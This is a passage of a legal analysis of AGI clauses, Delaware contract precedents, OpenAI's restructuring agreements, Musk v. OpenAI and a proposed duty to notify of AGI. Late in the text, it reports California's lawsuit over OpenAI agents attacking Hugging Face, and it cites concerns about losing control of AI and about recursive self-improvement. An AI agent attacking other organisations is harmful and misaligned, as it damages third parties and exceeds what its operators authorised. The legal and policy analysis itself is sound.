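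A duty of good faith can be fairly easy to meet. In *Allen v. Encore* (2013), an investor complained that a committee had negotiated feebly when an energy partnership's controlling owner bought out everyone else. The partnership agreement defined good faith as a belief that a decision was in the partnership's best interests. The Delaware Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the investor hadn't alleged facts suggesting that the committee's members believed otherwise. Under a definition like that, directors who honestly but carelessly conclude that a system isn't AGI have acted in good faith. But a judge could infer that they didn't believe their conclusion if it was unreasonable enough.

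#### The lawyers' opinion in *Boardwalk*

*Boardwalk Pipeline v. Bandera* concerned a right that depended on an expert's opinion, much as an AGI clause might depend on evaluators. The conglomerate Loews controlled Boardwalk, a gas pipeline partnership. Loews could buy out the other investors at a price based on recent trading if it obtained a legal opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on the rates Boardwalk could charge customers. In 2018 a federal regulator proposed changes that depressed the price of Boardwalk's units. Loews obtained the opinion and bought out the other investors for about $1.5 billion.

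The trial judge found in 2021 that the lawyers had worked backwards from the answer their client wanted, and awarded the investors about $690 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award in December 2022 because the partnership agreement protected the managers when they relied on legal advice, and a second law firm had advised that it would be reasonable to accept the first firm's opinion. The Court of Chancery ruled for Loews on the remaining claims in September 2024, and the investors appealed again.

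An AI company's board could seek the same protection by adding a licence clause that lets it rely on an outside evaluator. If it wanted to end the licence, it could hire an evaluator known for generous definitions of AGI and get a second expert to approve the choice. *Boardwalk* suggests this could save the company from paying damages, even if a judge found the first opinion contrived. Without such a clause, the same conduct would look much more like bad faith.

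#### Rights a company may use selfishly

A party can act in its own interest without acting in bad faith. In another case that LeGrow discusses, the drug company Glaxo owed royalties for as long as certain patent claims remained valid. Glaxo disclaimed, or gave up, a key patent and stopped paying. The court allowed this because the contract expressly excluded patents that Glaxo had disclaimed.

Giving up a patent is a choice, though, while deciding whether a system is AGI is a judgement about a fact. A company with an express right to end a licence can use it for purely commercial reasons, but a board that must determine whether AGI exists has to answer honestly, whatever answer it would prefer.

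### Filling a gap

Every Delaware contract contains an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. Courts use it to limit how a party exercises its discretion, as in the cases about absolute judgement. They also use it, very sparingly, to deal with events the parties could not have anticipated.

*Dieckman v. Regency* (2017) explains the first use. Regency, another pipeline partnership, was merging with an affiliate of the business that managed it. The managers could protect the deal from challenge by getting approval from an independent committee or from the outside investors. An investor alleged that one committee member had close ties to an affiliate, and that the managers misled investors about this. The agreement didn't expressly forbid either thing. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed, because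 a right to approval is worthless if the managers can obtain it by deception. (The investors lost after a trial in 2021, when the judge found that the merger was fair.)

In a related case, *Gerber v. Enterprise Products* (2013), managers relied on an expert opinion that a deal was fair. According to the complaint, the opinion didn't assess what investors had received in the challenged deal. The court held that relying on it could breach the implied covenant. By the same reasoning, an expert's report that a system can't fold laundry would probably give a board little protection if the contract's definition covers only computer work.

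#### Johnson & Johnson's surgical robot

Of these precedents, the dispute behind LeGrow's opinion is the closest to a dispute over an AGI milestone. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion. It agreed to pay Auris's former stockholders up to $2.35 billion more if the business met ten milestones. Eight required 510(k) clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and J&J promised to pursue them with the efforts it usually made for its own "priority" devices.

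Within days of closing, J&J made Auris's main robot, iPlatform, compete against J&J's own robot. It later merged the two projects and dropped staff bonuses for most of the milestones. When the chief executive asked why the combined project was worth less than the two robots separately, the finance chief replied that the figure improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". J&J had shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and paid none of the $2.35 billion.

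J&J had an excuse for part of this. Six months after the parties signed, the FDA said that new robots like iPlatform could no longer use 510(k) and would need another form of review. The trial judge held that, under the implied covenant, the other form of approval would satisfy the first milestone. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the contract specified 510(k) every time and the FDA had warned Auris before signing that this route might not be available. The court declined to add "or any successor pathway", which the parties could have written themselves.

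J&J still lost most of the case. Once the FDA had approved the robot through the new route, J&J could have used that approval as the basis for later 510(k) applications. The court therefore upheld the damages for five later milestones and a smaller sum for fraud. The trial judge had multiplied each iPlatform payment by the chance of success the parties expected when they signed.

| Claim | Full payment | Expected chance | Trial award | After appeal |
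|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPlatform milestone | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | Nothing |
| Five later milestones | $750 million | 80% | $600 million | $600 million |
| Fraud over a separate milestone | $100 million | Assessed separately | $60.9 million | $60.9 million |

Selendy Gay (2026), the winning side's law firm, reports that the final judgment on 26 January 2026 was about $811 million. The difference is presumably interest.

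J&J's contract also listed ten factors it could consider when deciding how hard to try, including profitability and competition. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and Crough, 2026) explains that the court refused to let these factors override the promise to treat the robot as a priority. A board with a long list of factors it "may consider" before deciding whether AGI has been achieved should therefore not assume that the list permits it to do nothing.

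The ruling on the first milestone helps the company in the running case if its Schedule A is out of date. Suppose Schedule A names one version of a test, and the publisher has since replaced that version with a harder one. If the system passes only the new version, the condition in the licence hasn't been met. A judge would be unlikely to substitute the new version, because AI tests often go out of date and the parties could easily have planned for it.

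### Puffery and its limits

Puffery is talk so vague or boastful that no reasonable person would rely on it, such as calling a company "world-class". It can't support a fraud claim, because a court can't establish whether it is false.

In the J&J case, the company praised its own skills during negotiations and offered Auris access to a "global candy store" of resources, which the trial judge dismissed as puffery. But J&J's chief executive also told Auris's founder that one $100 million milestone was so "high[ly] certain" that J&J treated the money as "effective up front". J&J's deal team already knew that a patient had died in a related study and that the FDA was investigating. Although "highly certain" is imprecise, the statement was fraud because J&J knew facts that made it untrue.

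Under federal securities law, too, a slogan carries less legal risk than an assessment that listeners expect the speaker to have checked. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors had told minority stockholders that $42 a share was a "high" value for their stock. The Supreme Court held that even such a general word can be a misleading statement of fact if the directors didn't believe it and the evidence contradicts it, though the stockholders lost on another point.

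A remark that we live in the "AGI era" is probably puffery. "We are 80% of the way to AGI" is harder to classify, because it sounds like a measurement. An investor would have a much better claim if the chief executive said it after reading an internal report that put the figure at 30%, or at 100%.

Puffery is a defence to fraud but not to breach of contract. Ordinary contract terms also don't remove a company's liability for what it said during negotiations. J&J pointed to a clause that limited Auris's remedies, but Holmes and colleagues note that Delaware requires an explicit promise by the buyer or seller that it did not rely on statements outside the contract. J&J had given such a promise, but Auris hadn't. The buyers in Friday's share sale should check whether their contract contains one, because it could defeat a Delaware fraud claim about anything the chief executive told them over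 dinner. Federal law doesn't let investors waive its protections, but such a promise can make a federal claim harder to prove.

### "Publish" the OpenAI Charter

Paragraph 4 of the California agreement has become the main legal support for the stop-and-assist commitment. It provides that OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), "will publish" the OpenAI Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a requirement to adopt the Charter, and concludes that OpenAI has recommitted itself to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI.

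The plain meaning of "publish" is to make something public, and a company can publish a document without being bound by it. OpenAI knew how to write a stronger promise, because the operating agreement of its earlier company gave the Charter's principles precedence over profit. The California agreement also uses stronger language elsewhere, such as requiring the certificate to restrict what directors may consider on safety issues, but it doesn't require the certificate to mention the Charter.

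The second half of the sentence gives the critics a good answer. If OpenAI Group abandoned the principles, the Charter would no longer describe what the company "will use", even if it stayed on the website. The paragraph is also one of the representations the attorney general "expressly and solely" relied on when he agreed not to object. If OpenAI never intended to use the principles, he could argue that it obtained his agreement with a false statement.

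Some outside evidence supports this broader reading. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that the company's mission would include "using the principles" in the Charter. A lawyer in that office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". But Delaware isn't a party to the California agreement, and its officials were describing their own success. The agreement also excludes any understanding that isn't written in it.

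A California judge would probably decide the matter, since the parties agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. They didn't specify which law governs the agreement. California courts are more willing than Delaware's to look at evidence outside a text before deciding whether its meaning is plain, which slightly improves the critics' chances.

The best reading of paragraph 4 is somewhere between "publish" and "adopt". OpenAI Group must keep the Charter public and use its principles as a guide, but the paragraph doesn't turn each sentence of the Charter into a separate enforceable duty. The critics nearly accept this. In their 2025 statement, they concede that the stop-and-assist commitment would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain still described the requirement as one to "adopt" the Charter,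 but its compliance table lists the duty as publishing it and marks OpenAI compliant.

#### What OpenAI told the attorney general

A letter that OpenAI sent California's attorney general five months before the agreement is better evidence of what the parties told each other. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), written by its outside lawyers, made three main legal arguments:

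- OpenAI had not diverted charitable assets. These were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the capped-profit company, which it received in 2019 in exchange for assets at fair market value.
- The nonprofit had not broken the conditions of its tax exemption. A charity may pursue its mission through a business that also benefits employees and investors, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the company behind the Firefox browser.
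- The petitioners' remedies, such as handing the assets to independent charities, were unjustified. The nonprofit would keep control, so there was no conversion to stop.

The letter also accepted that directors of the new company would have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. (This was before the October agreement made an exception for safety and security.)

These arguments are sensible replies to a petition about property and control, but they don't settle whether OpenAI must follow its Charter. The letter contains evidence for both sides of that question. The lawyers cite the Charter as the source of OpenAI's mission and its definition of AGI, which suggests that OpenAI still gives it some weight. But they describe the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity", and a company whose mission is to develop AGI has less reason to stop and help a competitor.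 The 13-page letter also never mentions the commitment to do so.

The letter also quotes OpenAI's earlier promise that its "duty to [the] mission" takes precedence over profit, but it omits the words "and the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter", which appear in the version that Not For Private Gain quotes. A judge deciding whether OpenAI meant to bind its new company to the Charter would find the omission interesting, though the lawyers may only have wanted a shorter quotation.

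### "Safety and security issues"

On "safety and security issues," OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, but the agreement that the California Department of Justice published doesn't define the phrase. OpenAI hadn't publicly explained its interpretation by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. The missing definition doesn't make the phrase too vague to enforce, because some cases are clear. On any reading, it covers preventing a system from attacking other companies but not renewing an office lease.

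In the text, the phrase includes "all actions and decisions" of the Safety and Security Committee's members when they act in that role. If the committee takes up a question within its authority, the company's directors would struggle to argue that the question is purely commercial. That authority covers safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, so it includes unreleased systems.

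If the phrase is ambiguous, courts also consider how the parties have behaved. The committee's chair testified that nobody resisted when the committee asked to delay models. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the phrase doesn't cover release dates. No comparable public record exists for a decision about whether to call a system AGI.

A judge would probably consider each decision separately. If the board in the running case had the same rule, it should therefore vote separately on Thursday on who can use the system and on how to negotiate with the partner. A single vote on both would risk a dispute about which rule applied.

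### "Timely information"

OpenAI must give California's attorney general "timely information" about progress toward its mission before their regular meetings, which surely covers AGI. "Timely" is harder to interpret, because it could mean soon after something happens or in time for the next meeting.

The second meaning is more natural, because the sentence is about preparing for meetings. The parties also used more urgent words elsewhere, requiring OpenAI to provide one contract "promptly" and to give "advance notice" of changes to the committee's authority. A judge will usually assume that different words in the same document mean different things.

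Where a contract sets no exact deadline, courts generally require performance within a reasonable time, so OpenAI can't wait indefinitely. The agreement also requires senior people to be available to meet "more frequently as needed". If OpenAI had evidence of AGI and the next meeting was three months away, the attorney general could argue that the evidence made an earlier meeting necessary. That argument is reasonable but far from certain to succeed, since the agreement doesn't specify who decides what is needed.

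OpenAI would be in a much weaker position if it held a meeting and left AGI out. An official who receives a cheerful account of charitable grants, while the company's researchers believe they have built AGI, hasn't received the information that the meeting exists to provide. The reasoning in *Dieckman* fits this well, because OpenAI would be observing the procedure while defeating its purpose. (*Dieckman* is a Delaware case, but California contracts contain a similar implied covenant.)

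### A board's power to determine AGI

OpenAI wrote on its website in 2023 that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". The sample clause in the running case is similar, except that it specifies which evaluations the board is to use. Both let directors decide a question of fact, so the duty of good faith applies. The precedents suggest how a Delaware judge would react to different boards.

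| What the board does | Likely result | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Decides honestly, but wrongly, that the system isn't AGI | The decision probably stands | *Allen* |
| Declares AGI to escape a bad contract, with strong evidence | The decision probably stands | *Akorn* |
| Declares AGI on the basis of an opinion it arranged to suit itself | It depends on whether the contract protects reliance on experts | *Boardwalk* |
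| Relies on an opinion that answers the wrong question | The opinion may give it no protection | *Gerber* |
| Sees strong evidence and avoids voting, to keep a benefit | It risks damages for bad faith | *Johnson & Johnson* |

A board that avoids voting has one serious defence: the contract gives it the power to determine whether AGI has been achieved but sets no deadline for using that power. The other party could have foreseen that a board might delay and asked for a deadline. After LeGrow's opinion, a judge would be reluctant to write one into the contract.

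The other party would do better to argue that the board is abusing its discretion. Potter Anderson's *Recent Earnout Decisions by Delaware Courts Provide Implied Covenant Lessons* describes two cases in which sellers accused buyers of failing to collect customers' payments, or of reducing revenue, to avoid paying an extra part of the price. Judges let both claims continue without deciding who was right.

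Delaware courts also refuse to let a party benefit from the failure of a condition if that party wrongfully caused the failure. In *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021), a private equity firm had agreed to buy a maker of cake decorations for $550 million, then tried to withdraw because its loan hadn't come through. The judge found that the firm hadn't tried hard enough to get the loan and ordered it to complete the purchase. A board that tried to keep a payment from falling due by refusing to vote would be open to the same argument.

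In the running case, however, the partner wouldn't make that argument, because delay keeps its licence in force. The partner is more likely to sue if the board votes yes on Thursday, and would then ask for the evaluation results, the minutes and any message resembling the one from J&J's finance chief.

A postponed vote could hurt the buyers in Friday's share sale, who have no rights under the licence. But minutes recording that the directors waited until the buyers had paid would give the buyers strong evidence for a fraud claim.

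## Who can enforce a mission, and what happened in Musk v. OpenAI

The buyers in Friday's share sale could sue for fraud because they stood to lose their own money. Suing a company for neglecting its mission is much harder. A plaintiff needs standing (the right to bring a particular claim), and very few of the people a mission is meant to help have it. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, got such a claim to trial in 2026. He lost because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

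### Attorneys general and parent charities

An attorney general who sues over a charity must show that its directors broke their duties, for example by spending its assets on something other than its mission, but doesn't have to show any personal loss.

This arrangement is weak because nobody can make an attorney general sue. The attorneys general of Delaware and California chose to negotiate with OpenAI over its reorganisation, and the California Department of Justice said OpenAI's concessions would keep its charitable assets in use "for their intended purpose". Both offices agreed not to object, so either would find it awkward to challenge the reorganisation later unless OpenAI had misled it.

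A private person can ask California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's place, but the attorney general can refuse. The office declined to join Musk's lawsuit in 2025, saying it didn't see how the case served the public interest. California law also lets an individual director or officer of a charity sue over a breach of its charitable trust. In the running example, a director of the nonprofit parent who thought the others were hiding AGI could therefore go to court without the support of a board majority.

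The parent has standing to sue as a stockholder of the company, though it has little need to if it can remove the company's directors. Getting it to act is difficult because most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would mostly be deciding whether to sue themselves.

### The 2% rule for stockholders

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if the directors neglect their balancing duty. Section 367 of the Delaware Code allows this only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares on the day they sue. For a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

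The difference is large for a valuable company. The company in the running case is private and worth $400 billion, so its stockholders would need $8 billion of shares to qualify. OpenAI was worth about $852 billion in May 2026, so its threshold was about $17 billion. Anthropic is listed, and at its offer price of $83 a group of investors would qualify with 24,097 shares between them, worth about $2 million. In a case brought on the company's behalf, stockholders must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so critics can't buy shares afterwards in order to sue over it.

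Plaintiffs with enough shares to sue must still show that the decision fails Delaware's lenient test for balancing. Even if they win, they probably won't get money from the directors. Delaware companies usually exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though they can't do so for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance properly is not considered disloyal or in bad faith for purposes of this exemption, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

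The 2% rule covers only suits about balancing. Someone with a single share can still sue over a deliberate lie or a misleading request for a vote. A small stockholder of OpenAI Group could also argue that the rule doesn't cover safety and security issues, because its directors must consider only the mission on those issues and so have nothing to balance. That argument seems good but is untested.

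### Partners, employees, donors and the public

A business partner can enforce its contract but not the mission. Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for declaring AGI too early, because Microsoft would have lost a licence, but not for failing to benefit humanity.

Working for a company doesn't give employees the right to enforce its mission. Twelve former OpenAI employees supported Musk's case in 2025 by filing a brief for the judge to consider, but they weren't plaintiffs. An employee who knows about a hidden milestone can probably achieve more by telling the attorney general.

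Donors are in a better position to enforce a charitable trust than they used to be. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case, traced the change in a January 2026 decision, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt*, the state's Supreme Court allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees, partly because an attorney general can't supervise every charity alone.

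In 2005 a California court applied this to a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. Under the gift's terms, the money would go to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet the conditions. The donor claimed that UCLA had failed to hire anyone suitable, and the court let the claim proceed. A donor who gives money for a charity's general purposes normally can't bring such a claim, because the gift doesn't create a trust.

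Members of the public have difficulty enforcing the mission because they all share the same interest in AGI going well, so none of them has a special interest. The court in *Holt* deliberately excluded the general public from those who can sue, to spare charities harassing lawsuits.

People outside a company can still sue it under laws unrelated to its mission. In November 2026, for example, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the danger of the companies' systems and quotes warnings from the companies' leaders. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which an advocacy group may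 struggle to show.

### What a court could order

Musk sought about $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's return to nonprofit status, and the removal of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their roles (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*). The damages would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, as is normal in a charity case. Private plaintiffs rarely bring such cases because they pay the legal fees but don't receive the damages.

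A court can order a company to do something or stop doing it, but the order has to be precise enough to obey. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that their proposed wording "would effectively have me running the business", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

Removing a director through the Delaware courts is slow, while a parent with the power to remove directors could do it the same day. A stockholder generally first needs a judgment that the director was disloyal, or a criminal conviction connected with the director's job. The stockholder must then bring a second case and show that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm.

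A court could order disclosure if the plaintiff had a right to the information. Delaware judges sometimes delay a stockholder vote until the board corrects what it has told the stockholders. California's attorney general could ask a judge to enforce OpenAI's promise of "timely information". But an order to tell the public whether a system is AGI would require the judge to define AGI. It might also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech, which limits the government's power to make companies express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech. An order to give specific test results to a specific official would be much less vulnerable to these objections.

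Lawsuits also bring out information that no judge has ordered the company to publish. Each side must give the other relevant documents, and some become public at trial. That is how outsiders got to read the AGI definition in Microsoft's 2019 contract. But judges can keep documents sealed, and Gonzalez Rogers kept many sealed that weren't relevant to her January 2026 decision.

### Musk's first complaint and GPT-4

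Musk first sued on 29 February 2024 in a state court in San Francisco. He claimed that the founders' emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation together formed an agreement to develop AGI openly, as a nonprofit. He asked the court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His evidence included a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

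This request was weak for several reasons. Musk wasn't a party to the licence. He also hadn't sued Microsoft, which had the most to lose, so a finding wouldn't have bound it. The licence left the decision about AGI to OpenAI's board, so a judge would first have needed a reason to set the board's judgement aside. GPT-4 almost certainly didn't meet the definition, since it couldn't do most people's jobs without constant help.

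Musk withdrew the case that June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and gave no reason. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether any system is AGI.

### The federal case and the refused injunction

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) explains that the new complaint added antitrust, securities and racketeering claims and kept the main claim that Altman had violated OpenAI's charitable purposes.

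OpenAI was then planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop it. Such an order keeps things as they are until trial, so plaintiffs must usually show that they are likely to win. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the question whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust "a toss-up". She had also asked why Musk would give so much money without a written contract.

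The ruling was more encouraging for OpenAI's critics than the result suggests. The judge wrote that if a trust existed, "the balance of equities would certainly tip" toward Musk (Fortune, 2025). She also offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School read the decision to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that the judge needed more evidence (NBC Bay Area, *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*, 2025). OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control that May, though pressure from the two attorneys general explains this better than the ruling, which OpenAI had won.

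### Which promises could go to trial

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to reject the remaining claims without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that Musk lacked standing, that there was no charitable trust and that the fraud claims were filed too late. The judge refused on 15 January 2026.

OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing, relying on an older summary of trust law that expressly barred the person who created a charitable trust from suing to enforce it. The judge followed the current version, which expressly allows such suits. OpenAI also pointed out that much of Musk's money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts run by firms such as Fidelity that legally own the money once the donor pays it in. The judge held that Musk still had an interest because he had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. A contrary ruling would have left donors unable to sue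 to enforce many large American gifts.

Another part of the decision could help people challenging other AI companies. OpenAI argued that California's statute on who may sue over a charitable trust didn't apply to it because it was a Delaware nonprofit. The judge disagreed because OpenAI was based in California, had gathered its charitable assets there and had done most of its work there. A court might well treat the Delaware parent of a California company the same way.

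The judge left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. Musk said he gave the money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay nonprofit and open source, while OpenAI said the gifts were for its general purposes. The judge also found evidence from which jurors could infer deceit. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman wrote in private notes that if it became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

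| Claim | What Musk had to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | He gave money for a specific charitable purpose and the defendants departed from it | Tried, then dismissed as too late |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants unfairly kept a benefit at his expense | Tried, then dismissed as too late |
| Fraud | The defendants knowingly misled him and he reasonably relied on what they told him | Dropped just before trial |
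| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Microsoft knew of a breach and gave substantial help | Dismissed with the main claims |
| Interference with a contract, against Microsoft | Microsoft deliberately disrupted a valid contract | Rejected in January 2026 |

Musk had already dropped his claim that the founders had an implied contract and pursued unjust enrichment instead. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that he abandoned the fraud claims in the last days before the trial. These choices simplified the case, but they meant that nobody would have to interpret a contract about AGI.

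### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge could use their answers as guidance but had to decide the claims herself. On 18 May they took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims immediately. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) quotes her view that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

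The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so he needed to show that he hadn't discovered the breach, and had no good reason to discover it, before August 2021. His lawyers said the breach was incomplete or hidden until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

OpenAI had a lot of evidence that Musk knew earlier. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement the following March. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment was public in 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That post, written 11 months before the cut-off, was probably the hardest evidence for him to explain, since it made much the same complaint as his lawsuit.

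Musk's argument had some support. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told him how high the cap on investors' profits was, or told him that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the company. Musk could therefore have known that the nonprofit had opened a business without knowing how much it had transferred to that business.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk would struggle on appeal, because the date on which he should have known is a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, but they are more willing to correct legal errors, such as using the wrong test for when the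 three years began.

#### Questions the jurors never reached

OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict a "substantive" decision, while Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality". Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) supports Musk on this point, since the jurors stopped at the first question on their form. They didn't decide whether his donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it.

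The case didn't settle what AGI means either. No claim at trial depended on a definition. The January order spells out "artificial general intelligence" once and abbreviates it interchangeably as "AI" and "AGI", which would be a serious mistake in a case about whether AGI had been reached but made no difference in this one. The judge also excluded most evidence about AI safety. She told the lawyers that there might one day be a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

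*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a comment from the University of Western Australia, concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. That seems right, because few other donors could have got as far. Musk had given tens of millions of dollars, knew the founders personally and could afford any lawyer he wanted. But he also owned a competitor, which let OpenAI present the lawsuit as sabotage.

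### Time limits and secret breaches

Musk was wrong about breaches that stay completely secret when he complained that the judge had "handed out a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years. In California, the time limit for fraud claims starts only when the victim discovers the facts or has good reason to. Delaware usually allows three years for claims against directors, but its courts pause the limit while directors conceal what they did. In both states, the delay ends once a reasonable person would have started asking questions.

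The greater danger is a breach that is partly public. Suppose the board in the running case decides on 17 December 2026 that the system is AGI and hides the decision. In 2027 the chief executive remarks that "we are living with AGI now", and in 2031 a former employee publishes the minutes. The company would argue that the remark should have prompted questions in 2027, so a three-year limit on suing ran out in 2030. The plaintiffs would reply that executives talk like this all the time. The plaintiffs would have the better argument, but the company could still benefit twice from the remark, which might be too vague to count as fraud yet clear enough to start the three-year limit.

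Different claims over the same conduct can expire at different times. In Musk's case, the limit was two years for the unjust enrichment claim and three for the trust claim. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable assets, so the state could in principle bring a case about OpenAI's 2019 transfers until 2029, long after any donor could. The attorney general is therefore the most useful person to tell about an old breach, and also has the clearest standing.

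### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over their agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The complaint's title page lists two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The California Department of Justice wants civil penalties and court orders to stop the conduct and repair the problem.

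Neither ground is charity law, and the complaint's opening account of what OpenAI did wrong mentions neither its mission nor the October 2025 agreement. It alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper safeguards though it knew they were dangerous, and misled customers and the public about its precautions. The rule on safeguards would apply equally to a company with no mission. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, comparing it to the rule for cars and toys: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

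This was probably a sensible choice. To win a claim about the mission, the state would have to prove what "benefits all of humanity" requires and that OpenAI's directors failed to meet that standard. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can compare particular statements with what happened, and each violation can cost the company up to $2,500.

The same law could cover a false statement about AGI. If the company in the running case assured its customers in January that it was years from AGI, the state could sue over that statement without proving that anyone had betrayed the mission. The state would have to explain why customers were entitled to be told, however, if the company had said nothing.

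## How to write a notice duty that would hold

Under present law, a company that says nothing about AGI usually breaks no rule, so anyone who wants to be told needs a duty written for that purpose. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether companies should have such a duty. Some of the objections are good reasons to design it carefully, but not to reject it.

### The case for telling, and the objections

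Governments need time to prepare. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that they need notice before a company has systems that can automate AI research. Otherwise the company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

The paper singles out AI research because a system that can do it could help build its own successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) thinks that within six months of full automation, training methods could improve more than they have in nearly a decade. He is very unsure when that might begin, but if he is even roughly right about the pace, an annual report would arrive far too late.

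Secrecy also concentrates power. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes this argument and also warns of losing control of the system. If only five executives know about AGI, they can use it for months before a court, a legislature or their own nonprofit parent has any reason to investigate. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI development.

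Investors have a narrower interest. People who know about AGI can trade with people who don't, and securities law only partly prevents this. In the running case, the law does more for the buyers of new shares than for the existing stockholders, who could lose billions of dollars if the company sells those shares too cheaply.

The usual objection, that an announcement would make rivals speed up, has some force. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published data on the company's training progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he conceded that competitors would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that. However, the leading companies already seem to be racing about as hard as they can, and foreign spies may hear the news before the public does. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress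 but not from the Soviet Union. Rivals would gain most from learning how the company built the system, and a duty can require the company to disclose test results without disclosing its methods.

An announcement could also attract thieves, which is a good argument for telling a government in confidence first. Anthropic and OpenAI recently did something similar. Each was testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that the internet relies on. According to their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Thieves could target a regulator's files too, so a confidential notice should still leave out anything that would help someone copy the system.

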